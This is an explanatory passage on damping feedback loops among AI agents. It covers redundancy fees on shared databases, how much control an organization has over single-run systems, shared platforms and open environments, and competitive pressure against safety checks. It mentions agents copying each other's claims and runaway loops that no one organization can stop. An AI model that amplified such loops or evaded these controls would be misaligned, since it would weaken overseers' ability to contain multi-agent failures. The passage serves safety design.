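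A related idea is to charge agents a fee for adding text to a shared database, and to raise the fee if the text repeats what is already there. An entry that was 95% redundant would cost a lot. The fee would discourage agents from copying one another's claims, which is a form of positive feedback, but it would also penalize an agent that had checked a claim independently and reached the same answer. *Distributional AGI Safety* concedes that redundancy is sometimes desirable.

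An organization's ability to install such devices depends on its control over the interface. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organization runs, platforms that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments such as the public internet. An organization can impose any of the devices on its own agents in a system it runs alone, but on a shared platform it needs the other organizations' agreement. In an open environment, it can only limit its own agents and decide which others they deal with, so it cannot stop a runaway feedback loop between agents that belong to others.

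Damping nearly always slows agents down, which gives individual owners a reason to avoid it. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that agents with rigorous safety checks may lose business to faster ones without them, and suggests safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the problem with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales: ninety turn back, and the ten that ignore it return with a catch. Bariach and Law argue for investing as much in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. If a platform makes every agent wait the same two seconds between offers, no seller loses a sale to a faster rival by waiting, although all of them respond more slowly to real news.
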